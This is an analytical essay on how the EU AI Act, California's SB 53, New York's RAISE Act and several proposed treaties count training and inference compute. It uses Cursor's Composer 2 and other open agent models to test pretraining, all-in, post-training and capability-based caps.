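RL isn't on the list, but the general rule covers most of its compute. RL updates clearly count because they change the weights. Rollouts almost certainly count too, since they contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data. Running a separate model to score the rollouts probably counts, even though training that model doesn't.

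The rules also partly answer Epoch AI's question of whether a small model's total should include the large model that wrote its data. The total includes the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the large model, which is usually far greater. For example, generating 6.4 billion tokens, the size of R1's main fine-tuning set, would take DeepSeek-V3 about 10^21 FLOP at 4 FLOP per active parameter per token. V3's pretraining took more than 3,000 times as much.

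Compute spent on upgrades also counts. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run, including after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Moonshot would have to add the compute from K2.5's continued pretraining to that of K2's original run, for a total of about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP before counting post-training.

Providers can estimate FLOP from the model's design or from chip time, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. The chip-time method accounts for the share of peak speed the chips achieved, so low utilisation in RL need not distort the result if the developer measures it. The design method uses the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, but the guidelines give it only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Applying it to all 671 billion of V3's parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is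 18 times the real figure and well above the threshold.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models in full, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendments did not delay these duties.

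The threshold may be out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the 10^25 figure reflects 2023 technology and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

### When another company does the post-training

The EU treats a company that modifies someone else's model differently from one that upgrades its own. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the modifier normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model's properties significantly. It wrote in July 2025 that few modifications at the time would meet this threshold.

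Cursor released Composer 2 eight months later. According to Lee Robinson, Cursor's own compute was three times that of the Kimi K2.5 base, or nine times the EU's limit. If so, Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU. Cursor could object that a coding model isn't general-purpose, because the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks.

Composer 2 would probably be over the systemic-risk threshold too. The total includes the compute used to train reused weights, so it would be about 4 × 5.9 × 10^24, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If Robinson was counting chip hours and Cursor's chips did only a third as much work per hour as Moonshot's, the total would still be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

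A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model already had systemic risk, the modifier must also evaluate the new model and reduce its risks. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

A company that modifies a model using less than one third of the model's original training compute usually has no provider duties. An outside company could therefore add 30% to the compute of a model with systemic risk without having to assess the result, while the original developer would have to keep assessing its own model after a much smaller upgrade. The one-third rule is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification changed a model enough to make the modifier a provider.

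The limit also depends on how much the original developer discloses. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, a third of the actual compute is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot had kept its token counts secret, the limit could have been 3.3 × 10^22, about 60 times lower.

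### California and New York

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or "other material modifications".

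SB 53 names RL explicitly, unlike the EU's list, but doesn't name synthetic data generation. A developer could argue that generating training data isn't training, whereas the EU would count the compute used to generate the data if the data were private.

SB 53 is less clear about who is responsible when one company trains a model and another trains it further. The compute total includes the original run, so a company that adds a little RL to another developer's 10^26 model seems to have made a frontier model of its own. But the Act defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person has used or intends to use, which suggests that the company would have duties only if it had done most of the training itself.

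SB 53 also takes company size into account. A developer counts as a "large frontier developer", which has heavier duties, only if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (PolicyRisk, *California SB 53*). The legislature acknowledges in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

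New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. That provision would have included some small models distilled from large ones. The EU's total can miss these models because it leaves out the large model's training.

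Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's SB 53 more closely. The final Act therefore probably counts fine-tuning and RL compute as SB 53 does, and it may no longer treat distilled models separately.

### The case for counting only pretraining

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that regulators should ignore post-training compute. They wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, and objected specifically to the EU's decision to include it. They gave three reasons:

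- The scaling laws that link compute to performance are based on pretraining compute, so there is no empirical basis for a rule that uses the combined total.
- Fine-tuning compute is small, usually about 1% of pretraining compute and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model.
- Developers fine-tune the same pretrained model many times, often at different companies, so regulators would have to keep measuring it again.

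The point about size is now the weakest, as Composer 1.5 shows. The point about scaling laws is still partly right. Shen and colleagues' equation includes RL compute, but it describes small chess models, and nobody has published an equivalent for frontier agents. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company whose modification is obviously small doesn't need a precise figure, which reduces the burden of repeated measurement.

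Heim and Koessler accepted that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They found this tolerable because they proposed using compute only as an initial filter, after which regulators would evaluate the model's capabilities to decide which safety measures to require. Their argument is weaker for a cap, which would restrict what developers may train based on compute alone.

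### Proposals that would forbid training

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. The drafters want to stop progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using current AI systems. They chose limits on compute partly because countries that don't trust each other could verify them by tracking AI chips.

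A separate limit on post-training matters because some existing models were trained with more compute than the main limit allows, and the weights of some are public. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the treaty would prohibit repeating it, but anyone can download the model. The post-training limit would let a developer add only about 3% to V3's compute in one run.

Having two limits makes it important to define where pretraining ends. DeepSeek gave V3 two rounds of continued pretraining on the way to V3.2, and each took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Each round would be legal if regulators counted it as a separate training run, but illegal if they counted it as post-training or added it to V3's original run.

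In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed capping training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's main limit. He would also limit the speed of a running model to 10^20 FLOP per second. He wants AI to remain a tool and opposes building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He favours limits on compute because governments can measure it and it depends on scarce, specialised chips.

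Aguirre's speed limit is the only rule here that restricts inference compute directly. A system at the limit would use as much computing power as about 67,000 of DeepSeek's H800 chips at peak speed. In about nine hours, it could perform as many operations as V3's pretraining used. The limit restricts how fast a model runs but not the total compute it uses, so a developer could still improve a model's answers by letting it work longer.

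The table compares what each instrument or proposal counts.

| Instrument | Pretraining | Post-training | Inference | Downstream modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties above 10^25 FLOP) | Yes | Yes, including private synthetic data | Only to generate training data | Modifier usually responsible above a third of the original compute |
| SB 53 (duties above 10^26) | Yes | Yes, with RL named | No | Added to the original run, but the modifier's duties are unclear |
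| RAISE Act (duties above 10^26) | Yes | Probably, as in SB 53 | No | Probably as in SB 53 |
| Heim and Koessler (recommended threshold) | Yes | No | No | No |
| MIRI draft (ban) | Above 10^24 | Separate limit of 10^23 | No limit | Post-training limit applies |
| Aguirre (ban) | Above 10^27 | No separate limit | Limit of 10^20 FLOP per second | No separate limit |

### Why inference is missing from the laws

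Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared how the EU AI Act, the UK's voluntary code and a revoked US executive order treat inference. All three attach duties to training compute, and none to inference. The comparison doesn't include the RAISE Act or California's SB 53, whose threshold also counts only training compute.

In the EU, a provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. But the amount of inference compute that customers use doesn't trigger any new duty, even if a model becomes much more capable when it can reason for longer.

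Ansari lists four ways, from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of inference. The EU's guidelines cover at least the first two, because they count both fine-tuning and the earlier training of reused weights toward the total, but they don't cover heavy use of inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model made many attempts or reasoned for longer. These figures are an illustration, but they are consistent with the exchange rate between inference and training compute that Ord used.

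Regulators would have some tools for governing inference. Ansari rated twenty possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting it, and found that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. But Ansari assumed a commercial provider that runs the model for its customers, and judged none of the mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Rules for commercial providers would also not cover anyone who downloads an open model such as Kimi K2.5 and runs it on their own chips.

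## Is pretraining compute the right variable to cap?

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute, but as a first filter rather than a ban. A ban based on pretraining compute alone would be harder to defend, because a developer could stay under the limit and keep training by other means. Composer 2 is a good test case because Moonshot disclosed how much pretraining went into the base model, and Cursor disclosed roughly how much of Composer 2's compute came from that base.

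### Composer 2 under four caps

Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. To make K2.5, according to *Kimi K2.5*, it added 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, then 0.7 trillion of mid-training on long documents, long videos and long chains of reasoning. That makes 31.2 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from this base (The Indian Express). So:

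- Pretraining: 6 × 32 billion × 31.2 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Everything: 4 × 6.0 × 10^24 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- Cursor's own share: about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

| Cap (FLOP) | If regulators count only pretraining | If regulators count everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 10^25 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 10^26 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10^27 | Allowed | Allowed |

The choice of what to count matters only at a cap of 10^25. Composer 2.5 gives the same eight results, although Cursor used 85% of the model's compute for additional training, which implies a total of about 4 × 10^25. Counting only pretraining would not distinguish the two models, yet Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher on the same version of CursorBench.

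Composer 2 changes sides at one of these four caps partly by luck. Because the two counts differ by a factor of four, a model changes sides only if its pretraining compute falls between a quarter of the cap and the cap itself. Under a real cap, models would probably often fall in that range, since developers would have a reason to pretrain up to the limit and spend the rest of their budget on RL.

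The weakest assumption is that Robinson was counting FLOP. If he was, and if Cursor's share was all RL, Cursor would have trained on about 94 trillion tokens of rollouts, or more than 900 million rollouts of 100,000 tokens each. That number is hard to believe even though some of the share went into continued pretraining, so he was more likely counting chip hours or money.

If he meant chip hours, the total stays above 10^25 as long as a chip hour of Cursor's training did at least 22% as much arithmetic as one of Moonshot's pretraining. Under Epoch AI's assumed utilisation rates (5–20% for RL, 15–35% for pretraining), it did about half as much, for a total of 1.5 × 10^25. The least favourable pair of rates gives 8.6 × 10^24, just under the cap. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor used Nvidia B300s for continued pretraining. If Moonshot used older chips, each of Cursor's chip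 hours did more arithmetic, which would raise the total.

Robinson may also have meant only one of Moonshot's two long runs when he spoke of the base. Cursor's share would then be about 9 × 10^24 and the total 1.5 × 10^25, which is still over the cap. But if he was also counting chip hours, the total would fall to about 1.05 × 10^25 at Epoch AI's typical rates, and slightly lower utilisation in Cursor's training would bring it under the cap.

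The pretraining column could also be too low, because it leaves out Cursor's continued pretraining. If that took more than about 21 trillion tokens, pretraining alone would pass 10^25 and both columns would read "Forbidden". Cursor hasn't published the number, but it is unlikely to be that high, since 21 trillion is more than Moonshot used for K2's original run.

### What speaks for a pretraining cap

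Heim and Koessler think post-training is unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others that had orders of magnitude more pretraining. They add that some enhancements work better on larger models. To allow for future improvements in post-training, a regulator could set the limit at about a tenth of the pretraining compute that worries it.

Pretraining is also convenient to regulate. A developer can work out the compute from the model's design and the amount of data, so it knows before the run starts whether the run is legal. A cloud company can check how many chips a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer can tune a model to do well or badly on a particular benchmark, but it can't easily cheat on a compute limit, because less compute generally means a weaker model.

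Large runs are also easy to spot. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3 run, 10^26 FLOP of pretraining would occupy about 37,000 H800 chips for three months, 10^25 about 3,700, and 10^24 about 370. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25, at a rental price they call optimistic. At that price, 10^24 FLOP would cost $0.7 million, which many companies and some universities could afford.

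This is a problem for anyone who wants a pretraining cap to limit agents, because strong open agents haven't needed much pretraining. Two recent models, unrelated to Kimi K2 despite their names, add to the evidence from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from SKT, a South Korean telecoms company. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six open models designed for agentic tasks, and the table lists the 375-billion-parameter version.

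| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 23 billion | About 10T | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.2T | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9.8 billion | 29.2T | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 billion | 16.6T | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Composer 2 and 2.5 (Kimi K2.5) | 32 billion | 31.2T | 6.0 × 10^24 |

K2-Horizon's figure counts only synthetic text, so it is a minimum if the developers also used ordinary text. A pretraining cap of 10^25 would have allowed every model in the table, and a cap of 10^24 would have forbidden them all. A cap low enough to stop these agents would be near the level where runs are cheap and hard to detect. A cap of 10^26, where runs are easiest to detect, would have affected none of them.

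Heim and Koessler give a reason not to turn their threshold into a cap. They say regulators should attach mild requirements to crude measures of risk and save costly or definitive ones for better measures. They call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, each only roughly. They make an exception to this rule for limits high enough to affect only a few rich companies. A cap is a ban, which is about as definitive as a requirement can be, so by their reasoning a pretraining cap should be high.

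### Has post-training let a model leapfrog?

In coding, Composer 2 comes close. It scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. The model it was built from scored 36.0. Cursor wrote the benchmark, but there is some outside support for Composer 2's successor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding-agent index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and first on the firm's hard subset of SWE-bench Pro.

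Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows how much pretraining the rival models had. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says only that Composer 2 is probably smaller than closed models of similar ability. If Opus 4.6 had ten times as much pretraining as Kimi K2.5, Cursor's training made up for that gap. That would not refute Heim and Koessler, who ruled out skipping "multiple generations", but it would use up their entire suggested buffer.

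The result also depends on the kind of work. Composer 2.5 kept up with GPT-5.5 on coding benchmarks but not on the more varied Terminal-Bench. Cursor moved to a larger base model for a system that, according to The Decoder, was meant to work beyond coding. So the leapfrog claim is better supported for general agents than for specialized ones.

Using the claim to defend a cap has a deeper problem. Heim and Koessler argue that post-training can raise models' absolute capabilities but is less likely to change how they rank against each other. Rank matters for a filter, which is meant to find the most capable models. But a cap meant to keep AI from acting as a competent agent depends on absolute capability. If better post-training improves every model equally, the ranking stays the same, but models under the cap can become the competent agents it was meant to prevent.

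After RL, Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 27 points more than GPT-4.5 scored in February 2025. Some of the gap may come from memorised fixes and different harnesses, and GPT-4.5 would presumably have beaten the small model with the same RL. But the small model is still a better coding agent than most people expected from any model in early 2025. If Qwen pretrained it on as many as 30 trillion tokens, that took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so none of the caps in the first table would have restricted its pretraining.

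The claim that enhancements work better on larger models has mixed support. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, RL helped more after more pretraining, and in that case a cap would also reduce the gains from RL. But Liu and colleagues' larger coding model gained no more than the smaller one, and in the mathematics experiments relevant text raised the gain from RL more reliably than size did. A capped developer could therefore recover some of the loss by choosing more relevant training text.

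A tenfold buffer would last about two years if post-training makes models three times more efficient each year, as Anthropic informally estimated. At MIRI's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year, which covers every kind of algorithmic progress, it would last 7 to 10 months. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to revise thresholds, and they list algorithmic progress as a reason to lower them. But at three times a year, a cap of 10^25 would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 within two years, below every model in the second table. Companies that had bought chips for runs that were legal at the time would fight each cut.

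Ord's exchange rate, however, suggests that getting around a pretraining cap by adding RL alone would take a lot of compute. A developer with 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and the same amount of RL would need 1,000 times as much RL, or 10^28 FLOP, to match a rival with ten times the pretraining. If RL scales twice as well as Ord thinks, the developer would need about 32 times as much, or 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are higher than the 10^26 FLOP that the forbidden pretraining run would use. Cursor and Liu and colleagues improved their models with far less compute than this because they also improved their tasks, rewards and data, which a cap on compute doesn't limit.

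### What the cap would not reach

The clearest gap in a pretraining cap is the base models that developers have already released. For Composer 2, Cursor downloaded Moonshot's K2.5 instead of pretraining its own base model. A cap of 10^24 would have forbidden Moonshot's run, but a cap that took effect after Moonshot published the weights would stop Cursor only if regulators counted the compute used to pretrain K2.5. If they counted only new pretraining, Cursor could have continued pretraining K2.5 on about 5 trillion more tokens under the same cap, and then done any amount of RL.

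Ansari cites one researcher who argues that capable open models make compute controls partly obsolete, because deployment no longer depends on a few cloud companies. Ansari also cites one who argues that restricting open models without hardware controls would only move the risk elsewhere. A cap would still matter in the longer run, because K2.5 will age and nobody could legally publish a much larger replacement. Its long-run effect depends on how far developers can improve an old base model, and Cursor has improved K2.5 twice so far.

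The second gap is RL, which a cap on pretraining compute doesn't count. Heim and Koessler foresaw that pretraining might become less important but expected the change to be gradual. Less than two years after they wrote, Composer 1.5 came out, with more compute spent on post-training than on pretraining. With Composer 2.5's 85:15 split between post-training and pretraining, a developer could use nearly 7 × 10^25 in total and still comply with a 10^25 pretraining cap.

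A cap on pretraining compute doesn't account for differences in data, because a FLOP count treats all tokens alike. Qin and colleagues' model became much better at coding tasks during the stage that introduced agent transcripts. SKT reports a similar effect between two models. It trained A.X K2 on about 8.2 trillion tokens, down from about 10 trillion for its predecessor, A.X K1, and the new model scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* attributes the gains to better filtering and a mixture of text aimed at agentic work. SKT also used newer post-training methods, so the gains can't be attributed to data alone.

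The K2-Horizon developers began adding agent transcripts to the training data before post-training, when they extended the model's context length. They report that their model ranks first or second on most agentic and coding benchmarks against four other open models, most of which are larger. They chose those models and ran the comparison themselves, but they have published checkpoints from every stage, along with the data and code, so others could measure how much the early transcripts helped.

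### A cap on all-in compute

A cap of 10^25 on total compute would have blocked Composer 2, even if the count restarted whenever weights changed hands, because Cursor alone used 1.8 × 10^25. (This again assumes that Robinson counted FLOP.) Such a cap would also remove the incentive to relabel pretraining as something else.

The cap might not weaken the agent much. A developer who started from K2.5 would have had about 4 × 10^24 FLOP left under the cap, or 22% of what Cursor used. Composer 1.5 gained 1.4 to 2.1 points per doubling of RL, and at that rate the smaller budget would lower the agent's score by 3 to 5 points. By comparison, Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than K2.5 on CursorBench. Cursor's gains from Composer 2 to 2.5 suggest a larger loss, but that upgrade also included new methods.

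Distillation is a loophole in an all-in cap on training compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3.2 on the output of six specialist models. If the count included the compute for generating that output but left out the specialists' own RL, as the EU's rules seem to do for parent models, a developer could do most of its RL in models that never count towards the total. Counting the specialists' training closes the loophole, but it's unclear how far back to count, since much of the text on the web now comes from large models too. An all-in training cap also ignores inference and data quality.

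All-in compute is harder to verify than pretraining compute because RL doesn't have to happen in one place. Cursor's production run for Composer 2 used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. Another company, Fireworks, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. These clusters downloaded new weights from commodity cloud storage, and each update was only a few gigabytes because RL changes the weights so little at each step.

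To an inspector, one of the rollout clusters would have looked much like a service answering customers. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to keep records of computing and verify them for regulators, and notes that checks on training rely on large, identifiable customers with long jobs. Inference arrives as huge numbers of small automated requests. Generating rollouts resembles both because it is one customer's long job made up of millions of requests. Billing records would probably reveal it if the developer rents its chips, but not if it owns them.

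Developers do keep useful records. To recover from crashes, Cursor saves finished groups of rollouts, labeled with the model version that produced them. An auditor with access to files like these could estimate the number of tokens if the developer had not deleted any.

### A separate limit on post-training

MIRI's draft treaty would forbid any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. Cursor's share of the compute used to train Composer 2 is about 180 times that limit. DeepSeek V3.2 would probably exceed it too, since its post-training used more than 10% as much compute as its pretraining. Because the limit applies to anyone who trains a model further, it covers developers who start from public weights, which a pretraining cap can't do.

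The limit would miss small runs that work well. Together AI's DeepSWE run nearly doubled a model's score on SWE-bench Verified in about 9,200 chip hours. Even if the chips had run at the peak speed Epoch AI assumes for H800s, the run would have used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the limit. A.X K2's post-training used about 0.3 trillion tokens, or roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, so it might also be legal.

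Lowering the limit to include such runs would create a problem that Heim and Koessler raise about biology. The revoked US executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They say a special threshold like this makes sense only if compute predicts risk in that field and few enough developers fall within its scope. Neither condition is clearly true of post-training. Liu and colleagues got about 10 points more from one recipe than from another on the same weights, using only one machine with eight chips.

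The effect of a cap also depends on where regulators draw the line between pretraining and post-training. K2.5's mid-training, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, would exceed MIRI's limit only if regulators classified it as post-training. Developers are already moving agent transcripts into earlier stages, as K2-Horizon shows, and a limit on post-training alone would encourage them to move more. The rule could instead cover every update after the first saved checkpoint, but developers save checkpoints throughout pretraining, so it would also cover much of pretraining.

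Verification is harder than for either of the other compute limits. At 10% utilisation, 10^23 FLOP is about 185,000 chip hours, or roughly 256 H800s for a month. Inspectors would have to find those chips among far more chips doing legal work. They could also look for the many virtual machines that RL for agents needs. But the platform that supplied Cursor's training environments also runs the cloud agents that Cursor sells to customers, so heavy use of virtual machines would be weak evidence of training.

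### Limits on RL environments

A regulator could instead limit the tasks that developers use for RL, such as by banning RL on long tasks that require tools. This would target what seems to produce agents, since DeepSeek's models became better at general tool use only after RL on such tasks. Together AI and Liu and colleagues also made large gains with 3,600 to 4,500 tasks each. A rule on training tasks could in principle cover those runs, which used too little compute to exceed any practical FLOP limit.

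Those small numbers would also make a cap on tasks hard to enforce. It would have to be in the low thousands to matter, and anyone can build that many tasks from public code. An environment is software, often a codebase and its tests, so there is no equivalent of a data centre to inspect. Cursor already has agents that make new environments. The cap would also miss developers who fine-tune on rollouts from another company's agent or put transcripts into pretraining.

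A rule also couldn't easily separate agent training from other RL, because RL in one domain can improve performance in another. Moonshot found that RL on visual tasks raised K2.5's scores on three text benchmarks by 1.7 to 2.2 points. These gains were small and in knowledge and reasoning rather than agentic skill, and DeepSeek's RL on reasoning problems barely improved R1-0528 as a coding agent. Transfer between domains is therefore probably modest today, but it may grow in larger models.

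Enforcement would have to rely on audits of training records and on whistleblowers. A ban on possessing the environments would go too far, because evaluators need them too. For example, a SWE-bench task is a test if the developer only records the score, and a training environment if the developer uses the score to update the weights.

### Capability tests

A rule based on tests would depend on what a model can do, whatever combination of pretraining, RL and data produced it. It would have reflected the improvement from Composer 2 to 2.5, which does not show up in a count of pretraining compute. It also would not restrict a large model that is a poor agent.

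A test result depends heavily on how the tester runs the model. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored lower in Cursor's harness. Moonshot's system for splitting a search among many copies of K2.5 raised its score on broad searches from 72.8% with a single agent to 79.0%. A regulator who tested one copy in an unfamiliar harness would underestimate what customers could do with the model. METR already has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models' time horizons reliably.

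Outsiders can verify a test result by running the test again, which requires access to the model but not to the developer's chips or data. This is an advantage over every compute limit. However, testing has to be repeated as the model changes. Heim and Koessler suggest retesting enhanced versions periodically and whenever they amount to a new model family, but not after every minor round of fine-tuning.

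Tests are least useful for a rule that forbids training, because nobody can run them until the model exists. A regulator could require tests at checkpoints during training and stop the run when a score passes the limit, but the developer would still have the last checkpoint. Open weights make tests even less useful, because others can train the model further after its release. Heim and Koessler say that evaluators should fine-tune a model to bring out its full abilities. For K2.5, matching Cursor's later result could have taken on the order of 10^25 FLOP, about $7 million of chip time at their prices, plus the tasks and engineers that Cursor had. An evaluator without those resources would have reported K2.5's score of 36.0 on CursorBench, but two months after K2.5's release, Cursor's Composer 2 scored 61.3.
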